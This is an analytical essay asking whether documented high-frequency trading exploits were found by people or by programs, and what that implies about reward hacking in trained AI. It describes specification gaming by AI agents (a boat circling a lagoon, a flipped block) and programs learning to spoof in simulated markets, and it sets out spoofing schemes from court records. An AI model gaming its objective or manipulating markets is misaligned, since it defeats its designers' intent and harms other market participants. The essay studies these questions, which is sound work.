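# High-frequency trading exploits as evidence about automated optimizers

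## What is being inferred from high-frequency trading, and why does it matter who found the exploits?

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which computers decide and send orders within microseconds to milliseconds and hold what they buy only briefly. It followed the move from trading floors to electronic exchanges. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), HFT firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s. Market making means continuously offering both to buy and to sell, and earning the difference between the two prices. Some of these firms also profited from exchange rules and systems in ways the designers had not intended.

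That history sometimes turns up as evidence about artificial intelligence. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Trading firms had a strong incentive to profit, and they found gaps in long and detailed rules.
2. Training puts an AI system under strong pressure to score well on an objective, and objectives have gaps too.
3. So trained AI systems will find the gaps in their objectives.

The inference from high-frequency trading to AI systems holds only if whatever found the exploits at the trading firms is relevantly like the process that trains an AI system. That premise looks plausible if programs found the exploits while searching for profit, but it needs a separate defence if people found them and then wrote programs to carry them out.

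Writers who compare high-frequency trading (HFT) to automated optimizers tend to skip the question of who found the exploits, or to concede only in passing that people did. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls HFT a precursor of AI systems that will find and use loopholes in social rules, but in the same passage he describes the trading systems as running on "human-generated rules and strategies". On his account, then, HFT is a precursor in its speed, and he is forecasting that machines will find new loopholes. His *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021) treats Volkswagen similarly. Volkswagen engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it, and Schneier remarks that an AI might come up with the same cheat. That may be true, but the Volkswagen case isn't evidence for it,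 because engineers devised the cheat.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, start from the rules instead. They compare regulations to the reward functions that score an AI system in training, since both set measurable outcomes and thresholds and leave part of the intent unstated. Their examples of people exploiting codified rules include a 2015 paper by Budish, Cramton and Shim on the HFT speed race. The comparison between rules and rewards is fair, but it doesn't establish who or what searches for the exploits. Liu and colleagues do not rest their case on it; they went on to train models in simulated institutions. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, also move from the speed race to AI agents, and rightly say only that these agents may learn whatever the market mechanism rewards,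 including manipulation.

Who found the trading exploits affects what they are evidence for. Suppose people found every one by reading rulebooks and asking exchange staff. The record would still show that careful rule-writers leave profitable gaps, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether trial and error reaches such gaps. Someone who reads a rule has some idea of its purpose, can guess where its author made a mistake, and can call the exchange to check. A program that tries actions and keeps the profitable ones has none of these advantages, though it can try vastly more actions.

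The Belfer Center essay points out that people hold back because they worry about reputation and punishment and have limited time. A record of exploits found by people might therefore understate what a program would find, if scruples and fatigue kept people from looking further. It might instead overstate what a program would find, if finding the exploits took human understanding.

Exploits found by trading firms do not by themselves show what training will find, because a firm can send employees to talk to an exchange's sales staff and a training run cannot. One might argue that a firm is itself a kind of optimizer, since competition eliminates firms that miss chances to profit, and it hardly matters whether the survivors' ideas came from people or programs. This argument has some force as a point about incentives. Schneier considers a related idea, Joel Bakan's comparison of corporations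 to immortal sociopaths, and answers that people still make the corporation's decisions.

### Exploits, optimizers and gamed objectives

An exploit is a way of profiting from a market's rules or systems that their designers did not intend, whether or not it is legal. This definition is broader than Schneier's "hack", which follows the rules while defeating their purpose. It therefore includes spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, and it is the behaviour regulators most fear a learning program will pick up.

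An automated optimizer is a program that searches for whatever scores best on a given measure. Learning algorithms are optimizers, and so are genetic algorithms, which keep the best-scoring candidates from a population and alter and combine them to make new ones. A program that places orders by following fixed instructions is not an optimizer, even if it does so in two microseconds, because it doesn't search for anything.

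Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while missing what its author wanted. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the standard example in *AI Finds A Way*, a 2016 experiment by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and its reward was the game's score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race. In an even simpler example from Google DeepMind (2020), the task was to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the program flipped the red block over instead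 of stacking it.

Dharna and colleagues add that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon. A flawed reward can be exploited only if the environment offers a way to do it and the program's available moves allow it. They also distinguish gaming the reward from breaking the limits that the designers meant the environment to impose. Markets have counterparts to both, since a trader can profit from the wording of a rule or from a fault in the exchange's systems.

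*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, applies the term to finance. It describes how a self-learning algorithm tasked with selling might discover that placing buy orders first pushes the price up. The algorithm would learn that this works without assessing whether it misleads anyone. The AFM is reasoning from games to markets, the reverse of the inference from HFT. It also overlooks that the boat gamed its own objective, whereas a trading firm games somebody else's rules to pursue its own objective.

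### The order book and the value of a place in the queue

For each share or contract, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting to be filled. These are limit orders, which specify a quantity and the worst price the owner will accept. Each stays in the book until an incoming order matches it or its owner cancels it. *Dynamics of Order Positions and Related Queues in a Limit Order Book* (2015) notes that cancelling carries no penalty. Free cancellation also makes spoofing cheap. A market order trades immediately against the best order waiting. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller asks, and the spread is the gap between them.

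Most exchanges rank waiting orders by price-time priority, which puts better prices first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) explains that without time priority, nobody would have an incentive to show an order earlier than necessary. Some markets instead divide each trade among the orders at the best price in proportion to their size. According to the same survey, traders in these markets can benefit from posting larger orders than they really want, because they get a larger share of each trade. Both rules encourage useful behavior, but traders can game them in different ways.

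An example shows what a place in the queue can be worth. The best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.01. A buy order for 500 shares is first in the queue at $10.00. Ana and Ben each want to buy 100 shares at that price, and Ana's order arrives a few microseconds before Ben's. A seller then sends a market order for 600 shares. The first order takes 500 and Ana takes the last 100, which she sells to the next buyer at $10.01, earning $1. Ben is now first in line, and he buys 100 shares at $10.00 from the next seller, who is reacting to bad news. The price drops to $9.98, and Ben is down $2. Their orders were otherwise identical, so being one place ahead in the queue was worth $3 to Ana.

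The sums are tiny, but an HFT firm competes for them all day. *From Glosten-Milgrom to the whole limit order book* (2019) estimates that, for the stocks it examined, the value of a queue position was of the same order of magnitude as the spread, which is what a market maker hopes to earn on the trade.

An order type is an instruction, defined in the exchange's rules, for how the exchange should price, display and match an order. Limit and market orders are the simplest. Others hide an order from view, tie its price to another price, or let the exchange adjust the price when the order would otherwise break a regulation. Such details can determine who is first in the queue, as they did with Hide Not Slide, an order type at the American exchange operator Direct Edge.

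Besides helping a firm's place in the queue, a lead of microseconds lets it trade on prices that are out of date. If a futures contract on a share index jumps, existing offers to sell a fund that tracks the same index become too cheap. Their owners rush to cancel them while other firms rush to buy, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. Traders call buying these outdated offers sniping. Aldridge, following Budish and his co-authors, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stays slow while its rival speeds up loses money to that rival, so both pay for speed and competition removes the gain. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured such races using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. They found that the races were frequent, lasted microseconds, and accounted for a substantial share of trading volume.

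### What a program can do for a trader

Quants use mathematics and code to turn facts like these into trading strategies. A quant might start with a hunch about why some pattern should make money, write it as a rule, test the rule on recorded prices (a backtest), adjust it, and pass it to engineers who make it fast. A program can take over part of the work at several of these steps, so "the computer did it" can mean different things.

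According to the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), firms in the early days of algorithmic trading programmed their algorithms to follow a trader's idea, business logic or a mathematical model. The programs could carry out a strategy quickly, but the strategy was complete before they ran.

A program can also tune a strategy or make predictions within it. The AFM gives the example of an algorithm with one fixed instruction, to buy if the price one second from now will be higher. In one version, experienced traders supply the forecasting rule, for example that a rise of more than 1 percent over the past ten seconds means the price will keep rising. In the other, the forecast comes from a statistical model with a thousand inputs, trained on past examples by supervised learning. The model's forecast may be far better, and no trader may be able to explain it. The AFM does not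 consider the decision logic fundamentally different in the second version, though it grants that one could. For the question of who found an exploit, the AFM's view seems right, since a better price forecast is not in itself a new way of using the rules. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) presents another tool of this type, a model that estimates how likely a waiting order is to trade. One of its inputs is the order's place in the queue, which someone else had already decided was valuable.

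Finally, a program can find the strategy. Reinforcement learning comes closest to this, because it learns which action to take. In the AFM's example, a market maker uses a program trained by trial and error to choose the price level for its next order. The program settles on the fifth-best level, because orders there contributed most to past profits. The programmer did not know which level it would pick, but had written the list of levels, and someone had already decided that the firm would be a market maker. How much of the strategy the program finds depends on how much people specified beforehand.

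### Five ways to come by an exploit

An exploit's provenance is who or what first thought of it, as distinct from what carried it out, and is a matter of degree.

A hypothetical exchange has an order type called Hold, designed for pension funds that trade slowly. Whenever the market price moves, the exchange reprices the waiting orders and gives them new arrival times. Hold orders keep their old arrival times because of an oversight, so anyone who uses Hold goes to the front of each new queue. A trading firm could arrive at this trick in five ways.

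1. The exchange or a colleague passes it on. A salesman mentions to a trader that Hold orders keep their time of arrival, and the firm's programmers build it in.
2. A person works it out from the rules or from tests. An employee notices that the rulebook describes new time stamps for every order type except Hold, sends in some one-share orders, and sees them trade first.
3. A machine tunes a person's idea. The employee already knows the trick, and a program runs through thousands of settings on past data to learn when to send Hold orders and how many.
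4. A machine chooses it from a menu that people wrote. A quant who has never given Hold a thought hands a learning program the exchange's six order types and a profit score, and the program comes to favour Hold just before the price moves.
5. A machine finds it among open-ended actions. The program may send any message that the exchange's computers accept, in any order. No one has listed Hold as an option, and after millions of attempts the program settles on a string of messages that keeps its old place in the queue.

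At step 1, "exploit" may not fit. If the exchange's own staff recommend the trick, someone at the exchange knows about it and may want it there, regardless of what the regulator who approved the rule intended.

The border between steps 4 and 5 is also a matter of degree, because people write every action space, the set of moves a program is allowed to choose from. The classification depends on how much of the exploit the listed moves already contain. If one of the moves is "place a large buy order, then cancel it", the action space already contains most of spoofing. The CoastRunners exploit belongs at step 5 because the program had only a boat's controls, and circling a lagoon was not one of them.

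The inference from HFT to trained AI systems needs cases at step 5. Cases at step 4 partly support it, because the optimizer at least takes an exploit that someone puts within its reach. Cases at step 3 show that machines can increase the profit from an exploit that a human found. Cases at steps 1 and 2 are evidence about people and the rules they read.

All five firms look alike from outside because each sends Hold orders and trades first. A striking pattern in a market also doesn't prove that anything clever produced it. In a 1993 experiment cited by Aldridge and by Inverso and colleagues, Gode and Sunder let programs bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, and the market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. Placing a real exploit on the scale requires evidence from inside the firm or the exchange, such as emails, code, test records, or testimony from someone who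 was there when the idea came up.

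## Who had the idea for the documented exploits?

The best evidence from inside both a trading firm and an exchange concerns Hide Not Slide, an order type at Direct Edge. This evidence emerged because a trader who had been losing money to the order type learned why and went to the regulator.

### Hide Not Slide

Haim Bodek worked as a quant at Hull Trading, Goldman Sachs and UBS before founding his own high-frequency firm, Trading Machines, in 2007. The firm had 25 people at its peak and accounted for 0.5 percent of all options trading, according to Chat With Traders' podcast interview *Haim Bodek* (2015). Early in 2009 it began to lose money, and Bodek couldn't see why. Its profits fell by more than $10,000 a day, according to a 2012 Wall Street Journal article that the columnist Matt Levine quotes in ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden*. Bodek suspected a bug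 in his code and took the problem to several trading venues.

On December 2, 2009, Bodek went to a Direct Edge holiday party and spoke to the exchange's sales director, Eugene Davidovich. By Bodek's account, Davidovich told him that the problem was the order type he was using, not a bug. Trading Machines had been sending ordinary limit orders. Davidovich suggested Hide Not Slide instead, and said that Direct Edge had created it to attract high-frequency firms.

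Patterson tells what is evidently the same story in *The Dark (Pool) Truth About What Really Goes On*, a set of excerpts from his book *Dark Pools*, without naming the exchange or its employee. Bodek drew one order after another on a napkin and asked whether each would lose out, and the employee said yes every time. Bodek had cut down on the orders he sent to the exchange, and when he asked why the employee was telling him this, the employee replied that the exchange wanted those orders back.

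The story of the party comes from Bodek, who had good reason to prefer an explanation in which his own code was not at fault. In 2011 he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. Its investigators examined the same events from the exchange's side, and their findings fit his account.

Hide Not Slide dealt with a problem that a regulation had created. An American exchange may not display a bid equal to the best offer on another exchange. Suppose the best bid anywhere is $7.99, the best offer is $8.00, and a firm sends Direct Edge a bid at $8.00. Direct Edge's original system slid the bid down to $7.99. Once the $8.00 offer had gone, the system moved the bid back up to $8.00 with a new time stamp, which put it behind any bids already at that price. A Hide Not Slide bid also appeared at $7.99, but it held a hidden place at $8.00 and kept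 its original time stamp, so it was already at the front of the queue when the offer went.

According to *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015), an SEC order against Direct Edge's two exchanges, a high-frequency firm that the SEC calls Trading Firm A began pressing Direct Edge in late 2008 for an alternative to sliding. The firm explained that it made its money from the spread and from rebates, which many exchanges pay to the owner of a waiting order when somebody trades with it. For that it needed to keep its place in the queue, and the new time stamps were making it lose that place. It wanted an order that would hide at its original price, "light up" when the rules allowed, and keep its time stamp. It added that with such an order type it would probably send Direct Edge 12 to 15 million orders a day, up from 4 to 5 million.

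People at Trading Firm A had diagnosed the problem and specified the solution before Direct Edge wrote any code. They may not have been the first, because the firm told Direct Edge that other trading venues already offered something similar. The SEC did not trace the idea further back.

Direct Edge then revised the order type with its customers' help. In May 2009 it was planning a new kind of hidden order that would trade only at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, and would trade there ahead of Hide Not Slide orders. Trading Firm A and another high-frequency firm, Trading Firm B, objected, and Direct Edge reversed the priority. Trading Firm B also asked for a change to "post only" orders, which normally don't trade on arrival so that they can wait and earn the rebate. It wanted such an order to trade at once whenever the better price was worth more than the lost rebate,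 and Direct Edge built that too. Customers read a proposal, worked out what it would do to their strategies, and asked for changes, which doesn't look like a search by a program.

Other traders learned less, although Direct Edge did announce Hide Not Slide in an e-mail to all its subscribers on May 27, 2009. The e-mail explained that an order would lose its priority unless it carried the new instruction. If Trading Machines was a subscriber by then, it had received the basic answer to Bodek's problem six months before he went to the party. But the later changes made the e-mail out of date, and Direct Edge never sent a correction. It gave the full details to Trading Firms A and B, a third high-frequency firm, and some others who asked. Without admitting or denying the findings, the exchanges paid a $14 million penalty, then the largest the SEC had imposed on a national securities exchange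 (SEC 2015). The SEC penalized them because their rules misdescribed how the order types worked, and it did not object to the order type itself.

In *High-Frequency Trading, Order Types, and the Evolution of the Securities Market Structure*, the legal scholar Stanislav Dolgopolov (2014) quotes a stronger claim by Bodek, that even the most sophisticated user could not have learned from manuals and regulatory filings how the top firms used special order types. The SEC's findings support this claim for the revised version of Hide Not Slide, but given the e-mail, it is too strong for the original version.

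His claim is also only about reading. From April 2009, Direct Edge's public technical specifications listed the letter h as a value that a firm could enter in one field of an order message to select Hide Not Slide. A program that tried each permitted value and tracked its profits would have tried h without a salesman's help. The SEC reported nothing to suggest that any program did this. Still, Bodek's learning of the order type from a person doesn't show that a program couldn't have found it once Trading Firm A had persuaded Direct Edge to build it.

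Bodek's discovery belongs at step 1 of the provenance scale, where the exchange passes the exploit on. Patterson writes that Bodek then used the special order types himself, to protect his firm, and felt he had become "one of the bad guys". Trading Firm A fits the scale less well. Its people worked something out, as at step 2, but they did so by asking for a new feature, which Direct Edge built on purpose, rather than by finding a gap in the rules. The SEC, however, had not intended the result. It had approved rules under which a sliding order received a new time stamp, and it did not know that some orders kept the old one.

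Other trading venues besides Direct Edge also took requests. Dolgopolov quotes an anonymous employee of Archipelago, an electronic market that became part of the New York Stock Exchange group, who recalled that many of its unusual order types began as requests from customers, typically high-frequency traders. In 2003 Archipelago's president said, "We have so many orders, I cannot even remember all of them." Many order types had innocent purposes, such as complying with new regulations or copying what human brokers used to do. Dolgopolov also cites a 2013 Australian government report, which found that some private trading venues there might be offering special order types to selected clients and advising those clients how to profit from them.

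A document that a colleague gave Bodek in the summer of 2009 also suggests that people devised the exploits. According to Patterson, it described a "0+ Scalping Strategy" said to be popular among Chicago trading firms. The strategy depends on having an order near the front of a long queue. If a firm's buy order trades and the price then looks likely to fall, the firm can sell at once to the buyers waiting behind it and lose only commissions. If the price rises, it makes a profit. The author explained this in prose, with goals and premises, and Patterson describes the strategy as a program based on an old technique from the futures trading floors. Bodek had the document for months but connected it to his losses only after the conversation at the party.

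### Ideas from watching the market

Michael Coscia's case has unusually direct evidence of who had the idea, because the man who wrote his software testified. In August 2011 Coscia, a futures trader, began using two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he was sentenced to three years. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge Kenneth Ripple.

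*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts for sale at 32755, in the exchange's units, which was above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Other traders took these for real demand, and somebody bought his five contracts. The program then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing sell orders for 184 contracts at higher prices. The price fell, and the program bought. It immediately cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and the program repeated it tens of thousands of times, for a total profit of $1.4 million.

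The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, as soon as one of them began to trade, or once the small order had traded in full. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), other traders filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders and 0.08 percent of his large ones.

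Coscia told investigators that he got the idea from watching the screen "for years or weeks" and noticing that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. He offered this as an innocent explanation, and the jury didn't accept it. Whether or not his intent was innocent, a person had the idea and the program followed instructions. Coscia did not invent spoofing, which Congress had banned by name the year before. He came up with a particular way of doing it at high speed, which puts the case at step 2.

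Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his home in London, also hired programmers. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with years of manipulation, including on the day of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), quotes his e-mails at length. In January 2009 he told a programmer that they now had to make the software workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". In February he explained that once he had sold, he wanted to "spoof it" down. He wanted his large sell orders to stay behind everyone else's at each price, so that they would seldom trade. He also wanted to be able to vary their size easily, so that other traders wouldn't notice a pattern.

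The first versions worked badly. In February and again in May, Sarao complained that he was "getting hit on my spoofs", meaning that other traders were filling orders he had intended to cancel. He asked for a "cancel if close" function to withdraw an order when the market price approached it. In November he asked another programmer for the underlying code so he could try new versions himself. By late 2011 he was on his fourth programmer. Sarao himself learned through this trial and error, by running a version, losing money, working out why, and asking for a change.

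Sarao was cancelling suspicious orders even before he sent those e-mails. According to the indictment, CME staff observed that from September 2008 he had been entering and cancelling orders before the market opened, apparently with a significant effect on the expected opening price. This was different from the trick he later automated, but it suggests he already knew that an order he meant to cancel could move a price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that he also spoofed by hand while his program ran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The plea does not establish every allegation in the indictment, but the requests to the programmers are in his own words.

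In Norway, two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, had the idea of exploiting an automated market maker, Timber Hill. They worked out that when it priced thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange, it moved its quotes by the same step no matter how small the trade was. Trading by hand, they pushed the price up with a series of tiny purchases and then sold Timber Hill a large holding. A court in Oslo convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

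People found this exploit too, but of all these cases it is the one a learning program could most easily have found in the same way. Larsen and Veiby only had to buy, watch the quote change, and buy again, without needing a rulebook or a contact at the exchange.

### Exploits with no known author

Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, manipulated the closing prices of thousands of stocks between June and December 2009, according to the SEC (2014). Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at the end of each day. When a stock had more buy orders than sell orders in that auction, or the reverse, Athena placed an order to fill the gap and built up the opposite position in ordinary trading. In the last two seconds before the close, an algorithm called Gravy traded heavily enough to move the closing price in Athena's favour. Athena accounted for more than 70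 percent of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks during those seconds.

Athena's staff knew what Gravy did and called it "owning the game" in internal e-mails. According to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law, the firm added more algorithms, called Collars, when Gravy proved lucrative, and the SEC found that these gave Athena's auction orders priority over others. In the end, more than 98 percent of Athena's auction orders traded at least in part.

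The SEC did not say in its announcement who at Athena had the idea, or when. Pushing prices around at the close is an old practice called "marking the close", so somebody may have set out to automate it. Or the firm may have built Gravy simply to get rid of its positions before the end of the day, noticed that its trades were moving the price, and decided to take advantage of that. In that case the program would have produced the effect before anyone planned it, but a person would have discovered it. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that Gravy searched for strategies, as an optimizer would. Athena paid $1 million to settle and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

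The origin of the CME exploit is harder to guess. When two orders match, CME sends a private confirmation to the buyer and the seller and reports the trade on a public feed. In the Wall Street Journal article *High-Speed Traders Exploit Loophole*, Patterson, Strasburg and Pleven (2013) reported that the confirmation often arrived one to ten milliseconds before the public report. A firm could use this as an early warning of price moves. With crude oil at $90.00, it might leave an order to sell one contract at $90.03 and another to buy one at $89.97. If the sell order traded, oil was rising, and the firm's computers could buy contracts before the trade appeared on the public feed.

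An official at Jump Trading, a large Chicago firm, told the reporters that sophisticated traders had known about the delay for years and had built it into their strategies. Others didn't know or didn't care. CME had told the CFTC in March 2012 that market data went to everyone simultaneously. One Chicago firm measured the delay over two weeks around the end of that year and found that it averaged 1.1 milliseconds in gold, 2.4 in silver and 4.1 in soybeans.

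The exchange and the trading firms disputed the word "loophole". CME Group (2013) acknowledged a delay of a few milliseconds at times and said it was continually improving its systems. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2013), which represents trading firms, called the gap "an inherent feature of all markets". Five years later, traders quoted in MarketWatch's *CME loophole again being exploited by high-frequency traders* said the problem was back.

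Patterson and colleagues do not name a discoverer. An engineer could have found the delay in an afternoon by comparing two sets of time stamps, but a forecasting model might also have detected it. If a firm trained a model to predict the next price and included the firm's own most recent trades among the inputs, the model could learn that a sale at $90.03 tends to come just before a rise. It could then make money from the delay without anyone at the firm knowing that the delay existed. This is conjecture, and the Jump official's remark suggests that people knew what they were doing. But it shows how a program could find part of an exploit through prediction alone, without anyone having a reason to write it down.

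It also isn't publicly known who first used an exploit at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange. Fast firms there have gained a few nanoseconds by sending the first part of an order before they know whether they want to trade. They then complete the message or deliberately spoil it so that the exchange discards it. The trick depends on how network equipment handles a broken message, so a network engineer seems most likely to have thought of it, but that is a guess based on the method.

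### Where the cases fall on the scale

| Exploit | Who had the idea | What the program did | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide Not Slide, Trading Firm A | People at the firm, who asked the exchange to build it; perhaps others before them | Sent the orders | 2, roughly |
| Hide Not Slide, Bodek | Direct Edge's sales director told him, by his account | Sent the orders | 1 |
| Coscia's spoofing | Coscia, from watching the screen | Placed and cancelled orders on fixed conditions | 2 |
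| Sarao's spoofing | Sarao, who refined it by trial and error | Placed, moved and cancelled orders to his specification | 2 |
| Norwegian day traders | Larsen and Veiby | Nothing on their side; an algorithm was the victim | 2 |
| Athena's closing prices | Unknown; staff understood and extended it | Traded heavily in the last two seconds | Probably 2 |
| CME's early confirmations | Unknown | Detected the fill and traded on it | Unknown |
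| Eurex's spoiled messages | Unknown; perhaps a network engineer | Sent, completed or spoiled the messages | Unknown |

None of these cases is known to belong at step 3, 4 or 5. There is no sign that Coscia or Sarao used a program to find the best settings, although that would have been easy enough.

### Which exploits become public

The way these cases came to light may limit what this finding shows about programs. Coscia and Sarao were charged under an American law that defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". On appeal, Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished him from the others. Judge Ripple answered that the difference is intent, because a legitimate trader may cancel in response to something that happens after the order is placed, whereas a spoofer never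 intends the order to trade. Prosecutors can therefore charge only people they believe a jury will find had that intent from the start.

Every successful spoofing prosecution will therefore find a human plan, because there would be no conviction without one. The convictions of Coscia and Sarao are strong evidence that both men planned to spoof, but they provide no evidence of how often programs spoof without anyone having planned it.

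Suppose a firm trains a program to maximise profit, and the program learns the same pattern of orders. Reinforcement-learning programs have learned to spoof in simulated markets, so this is plausible. The program's fill rates might look much like Coscia's, and an exchange's surveillance staff might well notice. But investigators would find no programmer who had heard the word "decoy" and no e-mail about moving the market. They would have to show that somebody at the firm understood what the program was doing and let it continue. Other provisions require less. For example, a neighbouring clause of the same law covers reckless disregard for orderly trading at the close. But a spoofing case might end with a phone call from the exchange and no public record.

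Later cases still centre on what people knew. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* describes an appeal in which one defendant argued that he had not realised spoofing was wrong and that the jury should have heard more about good faith. The court, which had earlier ruled against Coscia, upheld the convictions.

A trader accused of spoofing does, however, have a strong motive to blame the software, because it would be a defence that no person intended the strategy. Coscia came closest to arguing this. When investigators asked why his program protected the large orders from trading and not the small ones, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." But he never claimed that the program had come up with the strategy, and he could hardly have done so with Park on the witness stand. Sarao instead told Eurex in 2010 that he entered and deleted every order by hand. If programs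 had often found such strategies by themselves, one might expect more traders to have said so. The rarity of this defence is weak evidence, though, because prosecutors would tend to drop the cases in which it was true.

The intent requirement doesn't affect Hide Not Slide or the CME delay, which became public by other routes, but secrecy is an obstacle in both cases. Fortune's *The Wall Street Code* (2013) describes Bodek as famous among traders for breaking Wall Street's code of silence, which he did only after his firm had failed. Traders at several firms had apparently known about the CME delay for years before a newspaper wrote about it. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *High-Frequency Traders Push Closer To Light Speed With Cutting-Edge Cables* called many such firms "secretive about their trading strategies and technology". They have good reason to be, since an exploit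 loses its value once competitors copy it or the exchange repairs the fault.

Secrecy hides exploits of every origin, but an exploit that a person thought of is more likely to leak than one that a program found, so the documented cases may overstate the share that people thought of. Trading Firm A had to explain its idea to Direct Edge, whose staff then explained it to others. Coscia and Sarao had to tell their programmers what they wanted. Each conversation created a witness or a document. A program can find an exploit during training without anyone having to explain it. Its owners may see only that profits have improved, in which case they can't leak the exploit because they don't know about it.

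Suppose that programs find half of all exploits, but that an exploit found by a program is only one-twentieth as likely as one found by a person to become public with its origin known. The one-twentieth is invented, since nobody knows the true ratio. Programs would then account for 1 in 21 of the documented cases. Four exploits in the table have a known human source: Hide Not Slide, the two spoofing schemes and the Norwegian one. If the cases were independent, all four would have come from people about 82 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if both kinds of exploit were equally likely to become public. A list this short, collected in this way, is therefore compatible with programs having found many exploits.

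The court files and whistleblower accounts are equally compatible with trading programs having found some exploits and with their having found none. Most of the documented conduct dates from 2008 to 2014, and a program that only followed instructions could not have discovered a strategy. These sources can't show whether firms were running anything more capable, which the Dutch regulator has since asked trading firms in a survey. They do establish that people found several of the best-known exploits by watching prices, testing a rival's algorithm and talking to exchange staff. They also establish that in the two spoofing cases, the programs carried out the idea quickly and repeatedly but didn't come up with it.

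## What did machine learning do inside trading firms?

In 2022 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed high-frequency firms under its supervision about what was inside their trading algorithms. It designed the survey with advice from several firms, discussed the answers in interviews with the firms' specialists, and published the results in 2023.

Most of the algorithms contained some machine learning, including 80 to 100 percent of those that traded shares and futures. In options, firms relied on it less to choose prices but used it widely to set quantities, such as volatility, that feed into their trading. The models ranged from linear regression to neural networks and usually had hundreds or thousands of inputs. Firms updated them regularly, so a program's behaviour could change without anyone editing its instructions.

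Fitting such a model means searching for the weights that minimize its errors, so these firms were running optimizers. But almost all the models were supervised, and they were optimized to forecast prices accurately. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising. Programmers decided in advance what an algorithm would do with a forecast, and it could do little more than send, change and cancel orders.

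The AFM cautions that its sample does not represent HFT in general. The firms mainly made markets or did arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between venues or between related products. The AFM also supervises these firms. That probably had little effect on what they said about using reinforcement learning, which is legal, but it could have had more effect on whether they disclosed that a model had learned to manipulate prices. The AFM encountered no such case, but a firm that knew of one would have been very unlikely to report it in a survey.

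### A learned forecast and a fixed instruction

The AFM's example of an algorithm with one fixed instruction amounts to two lines of code. The first line calls a function that forecasts whether the price will rise, and the second sends a buy order if the forecast is a rise. In the learned version, the firm fits that function to past moments, each labelled with what the price did one second later. Suppose buyers are bidding for 9,000 shares, sellers are offering 3,000, and the price has just ticked up. The model combines these facts with its other inputs and estimates a 62 percent chance of a rise. That is more than half, so the second line sends the order. If the price then falls, the firm can add the case to its data and refit the model, and next time the estimate may be 58 percent, or 45. The program can still only send that buy order or refrain, however often the firm refits the model.

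A model like this can find patterns that nobody at the firm suspected. Firms make this more likely by supplying many versions of the same input, such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. They can keep an input without knowing why it helps. Some of the patterns will be other traders' habits. For example, one market maker might usually withdraw its quotes just before the others do, or a fund's program might buy at the start of every minute.

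The model can't find a new use for an order type, because whoever wrote the function that sends the buy order already chose the type. Suppose Trading Machines had run this program at Direct Edge with an ordinary limit order in the second line. Training would never have led it to the letter h, which selected Hide Not Slide, because none of the model's weights affected that field of the message. Its forecasts might have become excellent while its orders kept losing their place in the queue. Training wouldn't have led it to spoofing either, since a decoy order doesn't improve a forecast of recorded prices.

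This limit comes from how the firm divided up the program, and supervised learning doesn't always impose it. A firm could train a supervised model on its own past orders to predict how much each would earn, include the order type among the inputs, and always send the type with the highest prediction. If a few of the past orders happened to use Hide Not Slide, the model could learn to predict higher earnings for it without anyone having explained why it worked. That would be step 4 on the provenance scale, where a machine chooses an exploit from a menu that people wrote. The AFM reported nothing of this kind, and the inputs it encountered were all used to predict prices.

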